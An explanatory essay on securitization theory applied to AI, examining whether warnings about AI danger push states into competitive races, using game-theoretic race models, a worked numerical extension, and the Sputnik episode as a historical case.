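# Securitization of AI: Does Declaring an Emergency Speed Up Competition Between States?

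## What does it mean to treat an issue as a security emergency?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies steps outside normal politics, such as emergency powers, secrecy or trade bans. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s, and later writers applied it to climate change, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence (AI). AI is a puzzling case because people can hear the same announcement about a new system either as a warning that it could hurt everyone or as a sign that it is powerful and others may get it first.

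A danger signal is a message whose main point is that a technology could harm everyone, including its owner. A race signal is a message that hearers take to mean that a technology gives a decisive advantage and that a rival may get it first. One statement can be both, because the first definition depends on what the message says and the second on how people interpret it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of how American officials, experts and newspapers talk about AI, discusses a fairly pure example of each. The danger signal is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The race signal is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment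 firm. It describes a "free world", led by the United States, that faces a threat from rivals such as China.

### The Copenhagen School

Scholars traditionally used "security" to mean a state's capacity to defend itself by military means. Toward the end of the Cold War, a newer generation wanted the word to cover human rights, poverty and the environment as well. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the core of what became the Copenhagen School, had doubts about this widening. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver complained that it had no stopping point. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for example, had based a concept of security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Under that definition, anything that can hurt a person is a potential security problem, and the word loses its meaning. Wæver also thought the word would keep its old connotations. Calling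 pollution a security problem still evokes a threat and a state defending against it, and he did not think this was always an improvement.

Wæver instead proposed studying what officials do when they invoke security. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some utterances perform an action rather than describe one. For example, a bride marries by saying "I do," and a dignitary names a ship by announcing its name. Austin called these utterances speech acts. In Wæver's account, an official who calls a development a security problem is also performing an act, because the official is claiming a special right to block that development by whatever means are necessary.

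Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, points out that speech acts have no truth conditions, only what Austin called felicity conditions. A wedding vow, for example, can misfire but can't be false. An analyst who describes a warning about AI as a speech act is therefore not calling the warning false. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the same point about the word "securitization", which means that people were persuaded by the portrayal of a danger, whether or not the danger is real. The standard example is that traffic accidents kill many more people every year than terrorism, yet of the two, only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

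Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the framework's terms, with page references to the book. Suppose a defense minister tells parliament that a rival state is close to an AI system able to shut down the country's power grid, and asks for authority to classify all domestic AI research. The minister is the securitizing actor. The country is the referent object, meaning the thing that is presented as under threat and has a recognized claim to survive. Parliament is the audience that must accept the claim, and classification is the exceptional measure. The book covers five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), across which the referent object may be a state, an industry, a national identity or an animal species.

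The same book places every issue somewhere on a scale. A non-politicized issue is not publicly debated, and most officials ignore it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on it under the usual rules, and opponents can contest what they do. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules. Issues can move in both directions, and much of AI policy is politicized but not securitized, even where officials use the language of national security. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties, and that nobody had to declare an emergency to impose them. They think a regime in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every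 AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first.

### When a claim succeeds

The minister's speech is a securitizing move, a statement that presents something as a threat to survival. It becomes securitization only if the relevant audience, such as parliament, accepts it. The introductory textbook from E-International Relations makes the same distinction.

Many dramatic statements never get past this point. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American officials presenting Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether this framing succeeds depends on European firms, publics and policymakers, some of whom have commercial ties to Chinese suppliers and good experiences with their products. Max regards the outcome as open.

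It is harder to judge whether the securitization of climate change succeeded. Oels (2012) reports that it failed by the Copenhagen School's test, because no extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures followed. Yet in 2003 Buzan and Wæver defined success as a shared understanding that *enables a call* for exceptional measures, which is a weaker requirement than the adoption of any. Many people accept that climate change endangers survival. An audience can evidently accept that a threat is existential without taking unusual measures against it, so acceptance and action need separate evidence.

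Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, quoted by Stritzel, listed three conditions that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. The first is that the claim follows what they call the grammar of security: survival is at stake, the matter takes priority over everything else, and time is short. The second is the speaker's authority with the audience. A head of government or an intelligence chief starts with more authority than an academic, although technical expertise can partly make up for not holding office. The third concerns the alleged threat, some features of which make the claim easier or harder to believe.

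Wæver's doubts about "environmental security" suggest one such feature. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, a point he credits to Buzan, whereas security as states have practiced it is a contest of wills in which one side tries to override another's sovereignty. He offered this contrast as a way to understand the debate, not as a refutation. AI accidents are also unintentional. But defense officials are used to dealing with opponents, so if someone warns them about a possible AI accident, they may well identify an opponent to respond to. A warning about danger could then be taken as a reason to race. This is an inference from the concept, and only the record of particular cases can show how often officials react this way.

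### Threat framing and risk framing

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) separates two ways of talking about harm that the original theory had treated as one. It defines threats as direct causes of harm and risks as conditions that make harm possible. A hostile state that plans to attack a power grid with the help of an AI model is a threat, and thousands of badly secured grid controllers that would let any attacker in are a risk. Threat framing presents a danger as coming from an identified adversary who must be stopped, while risk framing presents it as a condition to manage through precaution and regulation, without naming an enemy. Corry calls the shift to risk language "riskification" and associates it with long-term precautionary government.

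Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare both framings with ordinary politics, adapting work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues on climate policy. A slightly simplified version of their comparison follows.

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the speaker describes** | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | A matter that policy can measure and adjust |
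| **What the speaker urges** | Defense against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
| **What the framing justifies** | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Compromise with other goods |

Real documents rarely fit one framing perfectly. Biden's order leaned toward risk framing, and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, leaned toward threat framing with China as the adversary. The Center for AI Safety's statement is harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat framing because it invokes extinction and ranks AI with nuclear war. But it names no enemy, so it does not qualify under the definition that requires an adversary.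 It has the stakes of threat framing but, like risk framing, lacks an opponent, which may partly explain why listeners can take such a statement in opposite ways.

Scholars also disagree about whether riskification counts as securitization. Corry treats the two as distinct. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) follows another group of climate researchers in placing threat and risk language on a single continuum. It lists words that mark each, including "urgent", "survival" and "emergency measures" for threat, and "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" for risk. Corry's narrower usage better suits a question about emergencies because it reserves "securitization" for cases in which somebody claims that survival is at stake. On the broader usage, almost any safety regulation would count as a mild emergency, so it would be hard to find a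 case without one.

Risk framing also has drawbacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that because a risk never quite goes away, people may come to accept insecurity as permanent and to monitor themselves. They still prefer risk framing for AI because they see it as a way to acknowledge serious dangers without a standing state of exception, and as more compatible with agreements between countries.

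### Humanity as the thing to protect

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state, usually humanity as a whole. One large danger then organizes many smaller security concerns beneath it. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) gives two reasons why the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups face each other, has dominated the field. Such groups can easily present one another as threats, and speakers who invoke humanity have trouble finding an audience. A scientist who warns of danger to the species has no equivalent of the national parliament, which can vote money and pass laws when a minister warns of danger to the nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a clearly defined outsider gives a group a firmer sense of itself, and humanity has no outsider. These obstacles are reasons to expect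 macrosecuritization to be difficult, though not impossible, and Nathan Sears's research on past attempts bears out the difficulty.

Treating AI as a national threat doesn't always conflict with treating it as a global one. A government might decide that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon, treat this as a threat to its own citizens, and require developers to limit what their models can do in biology. Other countries would also be safer, even without being consulted. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that such national measures can even make treaties easier to reach. They cite biological weapons, where states gave up programs out of national interest before they negotiated the convention that bans such weapons. By contrast, a government that fears a rival's lead more than the technology itself will tend to militarize AI and spend more on developing it, with less caution.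 At the extreme, a state that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centers before the lead became permanent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore consider the choice of referent object less important than how speakers frame the threat and which protective measures governments adopt.

Even a purely defensive measure can set off competition between states. In a security dilemma, classically described by John Herz in 1950, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If a government builds a guarded computing center to protect its networks from AI-driven attacks, a neighbor cannot tell whether the center is meant for defense or attack. The neighbor takes precautions, the first government notices them, and both end up less secure than before. The Copenhagen School's model of speaker and audience does not directly cover this reaction. A minister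 who declares an emergency needs the consent of an audience at home, but a rival state also hears the declaration and can react without accepting it.

### Moving an issue back into politics

Wæver preferred desecuritization, which moves an issue out of emergency handling and back into ordinary politics. His democratic reason was that those who hold power decide what counts as a security problem, so opposing them on such a matter is like playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. Elites can use this privilege for their own ends, and he saw no way to prevent that from inside the security field. He also rejected the assumption that more security is always better. In his terms, "security" means a threat with a response, and "insecurity" means a threat without one. Because both presuppose a threat, he thought it better if the question of security did not arise, and his slogan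 for reaching that condition was "less security, more politics!"

Wæver's main example was Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated nearly all social contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western advocates of détente, the policy of relaxing tensions, reasoned that reassuring these governments would remove the pretext. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo to overcome it. Wæver credits détente with softening the Eastern systems, but concedes that it was not the final cause of the change in 1989. He argues that the speech act itself failed that year because the regimes had lost confidence in themselves and nobody wanted to step forward and issue the call to order.

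One objection is that some dangers deserve an emergency response. Buzan himself noted that the security label has enormous power to mobilize people and money, and some writers on climate change want to use it for that purpose. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a government that insisted on normal procedure might act too late. Wæver could answer that a government can treat an issue as urgent without securitizing it, since a legislature can act fast and spend heavily under ordinary rules. Whether it will do so without an emergency claim is an empirical question, and governments' slow response to climate change gives his critics some support.

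### What the critics say

The audience is the most criticized part of the theory. Stritzel points out that a researcher often cannot tell which audience matters, what follows if there are several, or when one of them counts as persuaded. He traces this vagueness to an unresolved tension in the 1998 book, which on a single page describes securitization both as the construction of a shared understanding and as the utterance itself. The audience has no role if the utterance is the act, but the utterance is only an attempt if the act is the construction of a shared understanding. Thierry Balzacq, another theorist of securitization, treats the audience's assent as central. Vuori defends Wæver's position, replying that a theory of speech acts can take context seriously and that its focus on what speakers do also keeps them responsible for having spoken of security.

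Stritzel also asks what happens when the speaker is a dictator, which matters for any comparison of Washington with Beijing. Wæver's account of 1989 partly answers this question. The communist regimes survived for decades without popular legitimacy and collapsed when they lost support within the elite. So an autocrat also has an audience, a small circle of officials whose doubts outsiders rarely hear. Researchers can still ask who accepted a claim in such a country, but they will probably have worse evidence.

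Other critics think the theory puts too much weight on dramatic declarations of emergency. Croft credits Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans with "insecuritization" theory, and scholars often call this kind of work the Paris School. On this view, much security work is bureaucratic routine. Officials run databases, check travelers and screen investments every day without a leader ever declaring an exception. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald similarly argues that the framework focuses on what dominant actors say at the moment they intervene, and so misses the longer context and other ways people construct security.

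Dutch flood defense supports this criticism but also shows its limits. The Netherlands has a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner and a Delta Fund that guarantees about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. No minister has to declare an emergency for the funding to continue, so anyone who searched only for speeches would miss the arrangement. But this routine followed river floods in 1993 and 1995, which renewed attention to water safety and led to a new wave of institutions. A defender of the Copenhagen School can reasonably say that routines often originate in earlier emergencies. For AI, the practical lesson is to examine export-control lists and investment-screening rules as well as speeches, and to check whether an alarm preceded each of them.

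### A test for particular cases

The theory and its criticisms suggest five questions for any episode in which someone raises an alarm about AI. Who spoke? What did the speaker present as under threat? Who accepted the claim? Which measure followed? Was that measure cooperative or competitive? Answering the third question requires the analyst to name an audience, which at least partly addresses Stritzel's complaint. The fourth covers quiet administrative steps as well as declared exceptions, and its answer can be "none", as in Oels's account of climate change. A measure that follows an alarm may have other causes, so the dates of budgets and drafts matter as much as the date of the speech.

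The fifth question, whether a measure is competitive or cooperative, goes beyond the Copenhagen School, whose framework covers whether politics became exceptional but not in which direction. A competitive measure, such as a crash development program or a ban on chip sales, aims to gain on a rival or hold it back. A cooperative measure, such as an inspection agreement, binds or informs both sides. Some measures are hard to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine the United States requiring AI companies to guard the weights of their best models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that China cannot copy them. The motive is competitive, but the same protections would keep the models from terrorists and might slow a reckless acceleration, so China would benefit too. Motive and effect therefore need to be recorded separately in such cases.

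## How could a warning about AI push states to race?

Suppose an AI company announces that its newest model can break into most hospital networks, and asks governments to limit such models. For this warning to lead to a race, several things have to happen. People outside the company have to learn something from it about what AI can do, and officials have to conclude that the capability is worth having. Security agencies, whose job is to think about adversaries, then have to take over the issue and respond with secrecy and controls. Finally, a rival state has to notice and respond in kind.

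Each of these five steps is plausible, but all five together can still be unlikely. If each had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), all five would happen only about a third of the time. So it matters what could stop each step from happening.

### From warning to rivalry

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Some ideas are hazardous even without technical details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even if the idea is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning narrows the search. In the hospital example, a rival that had spread its money over many uses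 of AI would learn that hacking is a promising one.

Silence can backfire, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cataloged these hazards but didn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. The company's announcement would reveal little if rivals already had equally good models, and it would give them little to envy if it described a failure, such as a model that ignores its operators.

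When officials learn that a capability exists, whether they decide they must have it first depends on how much they expect the winner to gain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) observe in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states are unlikely to cut many corners on a next-generation fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because they would lose little by coming second. By contrast, Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A warning could lower such expectations by persuading officials that nobody can control the system, since a weapon is worth little to an owner who can't aim it. But evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, as with the hacking model, which frightens people because it is good at hacking.

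It also matters who handles the issue. A health ministry that hears about the model will probably ask how hospitals can protect themselves, rather than look for an enemy. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the logic of an arms race leads people to accept risks from military AI that established safety standards would rule out. They blame both AI companies and "AI safety" organizations for invoking a race with China and speculative extinction risks. Their paper critiques arguments and standards, so it can't show how far any agency's decisions changed. They also give an example of safety limits developed during an arms race. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for judging acceptable risk and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year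 per million people. A civilian regulator enforcing a limit like this could keep the issue from becoming purely a contest.

Agencies that see AI as a contest between states have reasons for secrecy and controls. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas). According to the paper, that view implies two priorities: avoiding rules that slow the country's own developers, and slowing its competitors.

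Secrecy has a mixed record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Katja Grace, concerns the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged colleagues to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed and alerted policymakers to the danger. Grace found that his efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project. Other researchers in the review argue that secrecy damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. A government could avoid some of these problems by choosing measures that aren't aimed at a rival, such as fixing hospital networks and telling other countries which security flaws to fix.

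Finally, for a race to start, the rival has to respond. The security dilemma makes this likely even if the first state adopted the secrecy and controls because it feared accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety measures and domestic capabilities, particularly if they think others aren't taking comparable measures. A rival can see even an offer of cooperation as a competitive move. According to one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

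A rival may also hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two is within certain sizes.

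### Racing to the precipice

The chain leaves open how much safety a competitor would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, and later work often starts from it. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, each with a certain capability. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

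The winner then turns its system on. The system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams, and let Δ be the gap between the leader's capability and the laggard's. Suppose both know Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, but if it takes too many precautions, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to drop its own safety just below s − Δ. Its options are then worth:

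- **Overtaking:** s − Δ, the chance that its own, less safe system works.
- **Conceding:** (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's system works, multiplied by the value of coming second.

The follower does at least as well by conceding as by overtaking if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, where e is enmity, s is the leader's safety level and Δ is the gap between them. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Close races are dangerous in this model because a small cut in safety is enough to change the winner.

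Armstrong and colleagues then asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a ceiling, where a higher ceiling means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. With two teams, a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if each knows both. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two are close, while teams that know neither can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

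This "curse of too much information" has an exception. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private if enmity and the ceiling on capability are both low. When both are 0.5, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with public capabilities and 78% with private ones.

### Adding a warning to the model

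The curse concerns information about capability. A warning about AI also carries information about danger, which the original model can't represent because it assumes everyone already knows that a system without precautions ends in disaster. This report extends the model by setting the probability of disaster to d(1 − s), where d is the hazard that both teams believe in. If d is 0.8, they think a system built with no precautions has a 20% chance of avoiding disaster.

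The laggard again compares overtaking, which is now worth 1 − d(1 − s + Δ), with conceding, which is worth (1 − e)(1 − d(1 − s)). Conceding is at least as good if s ≤ 1 − 1/d + Δ/e. The leader can always choose a safety level of Δ, because even a laggard with no precautions can't beat it. So the leader chooses the larger of Δ and 1 − 1/d + Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If d = 1, this is the original result.

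The table shows what different warnings do if the true hazard is 1, so that the warning is accurate.

| | Δ | e | d | Leader's safety s | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the warning** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 45% |
| **Warning raises only the believed hazard** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| **Warning also raises enmity** | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| **Warning also helps the laggard close half the gap** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

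If people take an accurate warning only as a sign of danger, it cuts the chance of disaster by more than half. If it also convinces them that losing would be as bad as a disaster, they end up worse off than if nobody had warned them. The two effects cancel out when enmity is about 0.73. The last row represents Bostrom's concern that a warning could show the laggard where to direct its effort. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured d or e for any government.

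The effect of a warning also depends on who believes it. The laggard's decision about whether to overtake limits how safe the leader can be, so that limit depends on the laggard's beliefs about d and e. A warning that persuades only the leader changes nothing, because the leader already wanted to be as safe as the limit allowed. Campaigns that address only the leading country's public may therefore not make it safer, though they could still help if their message also reached the rival or led the government to offer the rival something in return for restraint.

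A warning might change how bad people think a disaster would be, as well as how likely they think it is. In this model, enmity (e) is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning. If a warning makes a disaster seem twice as bad and changes nothing else, e falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader can choose complete safety. If it also makes losing the race seem twice as bad, e stays at 0.5. A warning about severity therefore helps only if it raises the fear of disaster by a larger factor than the fear of losing.

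### When disclosure makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, in a model where two states race to build a dangerous military technology. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 in the final score wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the leader's safety again approaches Δ/e.

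They found that disclosing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drastically cut safety. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races, because when luck plays a large role, even an evenly matched state gains little by cutting safety. In one of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it.

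The paper's historical examples illustrate both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force came to believe that it was far behind in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, while the United States had 40. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of the buildup. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close and prompted the United States to speed up. South Africa kept its nuclear program hidden and set off no comparable race. The paper uses these cases to illustrate its model, not to test it, and each has other possible explanations. But the missile case suggests that an alarming claim without evidence can be worse than a precise one.

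A warning can also affect decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States spent far more. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Warnings that powerful AI is certain and close may similarly push states to spend more, even if the people giving them want everyone to slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against giving in to unfounded hype for this reason. Their example was the excitement about language models in 2023, when they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied, which shows how hard it is to tell hype from an accurate warning in advance.

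### What the simple models leave out

Theorists disagree about whether the prospect of a shared disaster deters states from racing. The answer depends on whether a state believes that its own caution changes the odds of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI in a race that has already started and gives the winner nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. The model also assumes that waiting offers no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway at the same risk. Each player therefore expects the same harm whether it deploys or waits, so the harm doesn't affect its choice. Tan concludes that even "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of threatening humanity's existence, won't slow the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a player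 that is behind can hold back and let a safer competitor win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. In its model, two states choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause, and the cost of losing control of superintelligence can exceed the value of winning. Both states pause out of self-interest if they think this cost is high enough, and both race if they think it is low, particularly when they are evenly matched. In between, either each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The paper cites open letters and opinion polls as signs that the perceived cost is rising. But the result also depends on the advantage states expect from winning, and a warning that advertises AI's power could raise both that expected advantage and the perceived cost.

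In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses once, so no side can reward restraint or punish a rival for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard of running ahead of safety is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, unconditional racing is no longer stable. In one example, the intermediate range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1. A warning that raised the perceived hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it.

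Repeated play also changes the effect of enmity, which always reduces safety in the simple model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard is constant, restraint becomes possible at a lower hazard when a rival's progress hurts more, because racing then harms both sides more. They also found that restraint at intermediate hazards can break down if firms hide new capabilities for too long before deployment, since a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. So openness can help sustain an agreement even though it makes a one-time race more dangerous.

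If a government declares an emergency and then classifies its research, rivals will take longer to detect whether it has stopped developing AI and will have less reason to trust it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines both problems in a race between two firms. A firm that stops has to wait for its rival to notice. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped in time if each could see what the other was doing. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, and it always happens when trust is very low. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since a firm may wait to confirm that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

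Armstrong and colleagues allowed for more than two teams, but a race between states also involves several companies within each state. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, competing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, but a common rule on research spending would extend it to 69 months. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race and about 4% under the common rule. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 54%. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule. If Gan is right, an alarm that leads only to audits or voluntary restraint will do little to slow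 a race.

People may not weigh hazards the way these models represent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the risky option. In exploratory analyses, participants took more risks after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. But the risk was a private setback rather than a shared disaster, and the players weren't governments. The result is a reason to doubt that a higher d automatically produces more caution, but it doesn't show that warnings about catastrophe fail.

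Of the things these models leave out, domestic politics is the hardest to add. Emery-Xu and colleagues do consider types of government, and they suggest that democracies may try harder than autocracies to avoid disasters. A democracy would still cut its own safety efforts if it faced an autocracy that cut corners. But all of these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker, so they can't represent the audience in securitization theory. A minister who privately worries most about accidents may still try to get something done about them by talking mainly about the rival in public, because legislators vote for money more readily when there is an opponent.

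## What did the original Sputnik shock lead to?

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had set up a space agency and a military research agency, and Congress had voted large sums for missiles and education. People now call a rival's visible technical success a "Sputnik moment" when they take it as proof that their country is falling behind and use it to argue for national mobilization. Some commentators applied the phrase to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025.

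### What the satellite revealed

Sputnik carried no scientific instruments, and its battery died after three weeks. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) reports that Soviet engineers built it in a month to beat the Americans into orbit. The rocket mattered more than the satellite, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The launch showed that Soviet missiles could reach the United States. It didn't show that they could hit a particular target, and American experts thought they couldn't.

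Moscow had already announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on August 26, so even the range of its rockets wasn't news, though the foreign press had taken little notice of the test. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for October 10, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told President Eisenhower that the satellite was no surprise either. In November 1956 the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviets could launch one any time after November 1957, about a month later than they did. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the United States had believed.

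Quarles also saw a benefit in Sputnik having flown over nearly every country on earth without any protests. The CIA was secretly developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, and American officials worried about whether they had a legal right to fly them over other countries.

The United States could have launched the first satellite. The Army had a rocket capable of it as early as 1956, but Eisenhower gave the job to Vanguard, a Navy project, largely because he wanted the program to look scientific. He did so despite repeated warnings about the psychological effect of coming second. The earliest warning, from the research group RAND in 1946, compared that effect to the atomic bomb's.

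### Did Americans panic?

Opinion polls from the time suggest that the American public took Sputnik more calmly than the usual story holds. The National Archives tells that story in its material for teachers, which describes politicians and average Americans reacting in shock and demanding more spending on defense and science. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed the polls a year later at a seminar recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national firm's sample, only 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, while 36% thought it was behind but would catch up and 46% thought it was at least level. Gallup found that 60% expected the next great advance to be American. Six months before the launch, half the public had never heard of an earth satellite.

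Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it happened in Washington. Officials judged the public mood by newspaper coverage, which showed far more excitement than readers felt.

Some of these samples covered only one or two cities or a single state, and people may have grown more worried in November, when the Soviets launched a half-ton satellite with a dog on board. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. But people can think a rival is ahead without panicking. The polls suggest that Congress was responding partly to public alarm and had overestimated it.

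### Who made it an emergency

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to an aide quoted in a history published by NASA. His party needed an issue, because civil rights divided Democrats badly and Eisenhower had just sent troops to enforce school integration in Little Rock, Arkansas. Another Johnson aide, George Reedy, advised that Sputnik, if properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water." At Johnson's public hearings, generals, scientists and officials then described American failures day after day. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, declared that the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", and the editor of *Aviation Week* demanded to know why a country with vastly superior resources was losing its lead.

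A secret report added to the alarm. In the spring of 1957, months before Sputnik, Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, of the Ford Foundation, to study civil defense. The committee went well beyond civil defense. On November 7 it warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the recommendations, but newspapers reported the main findings in December. Sputnik gave the committee's conclusions a much more receptive audience.

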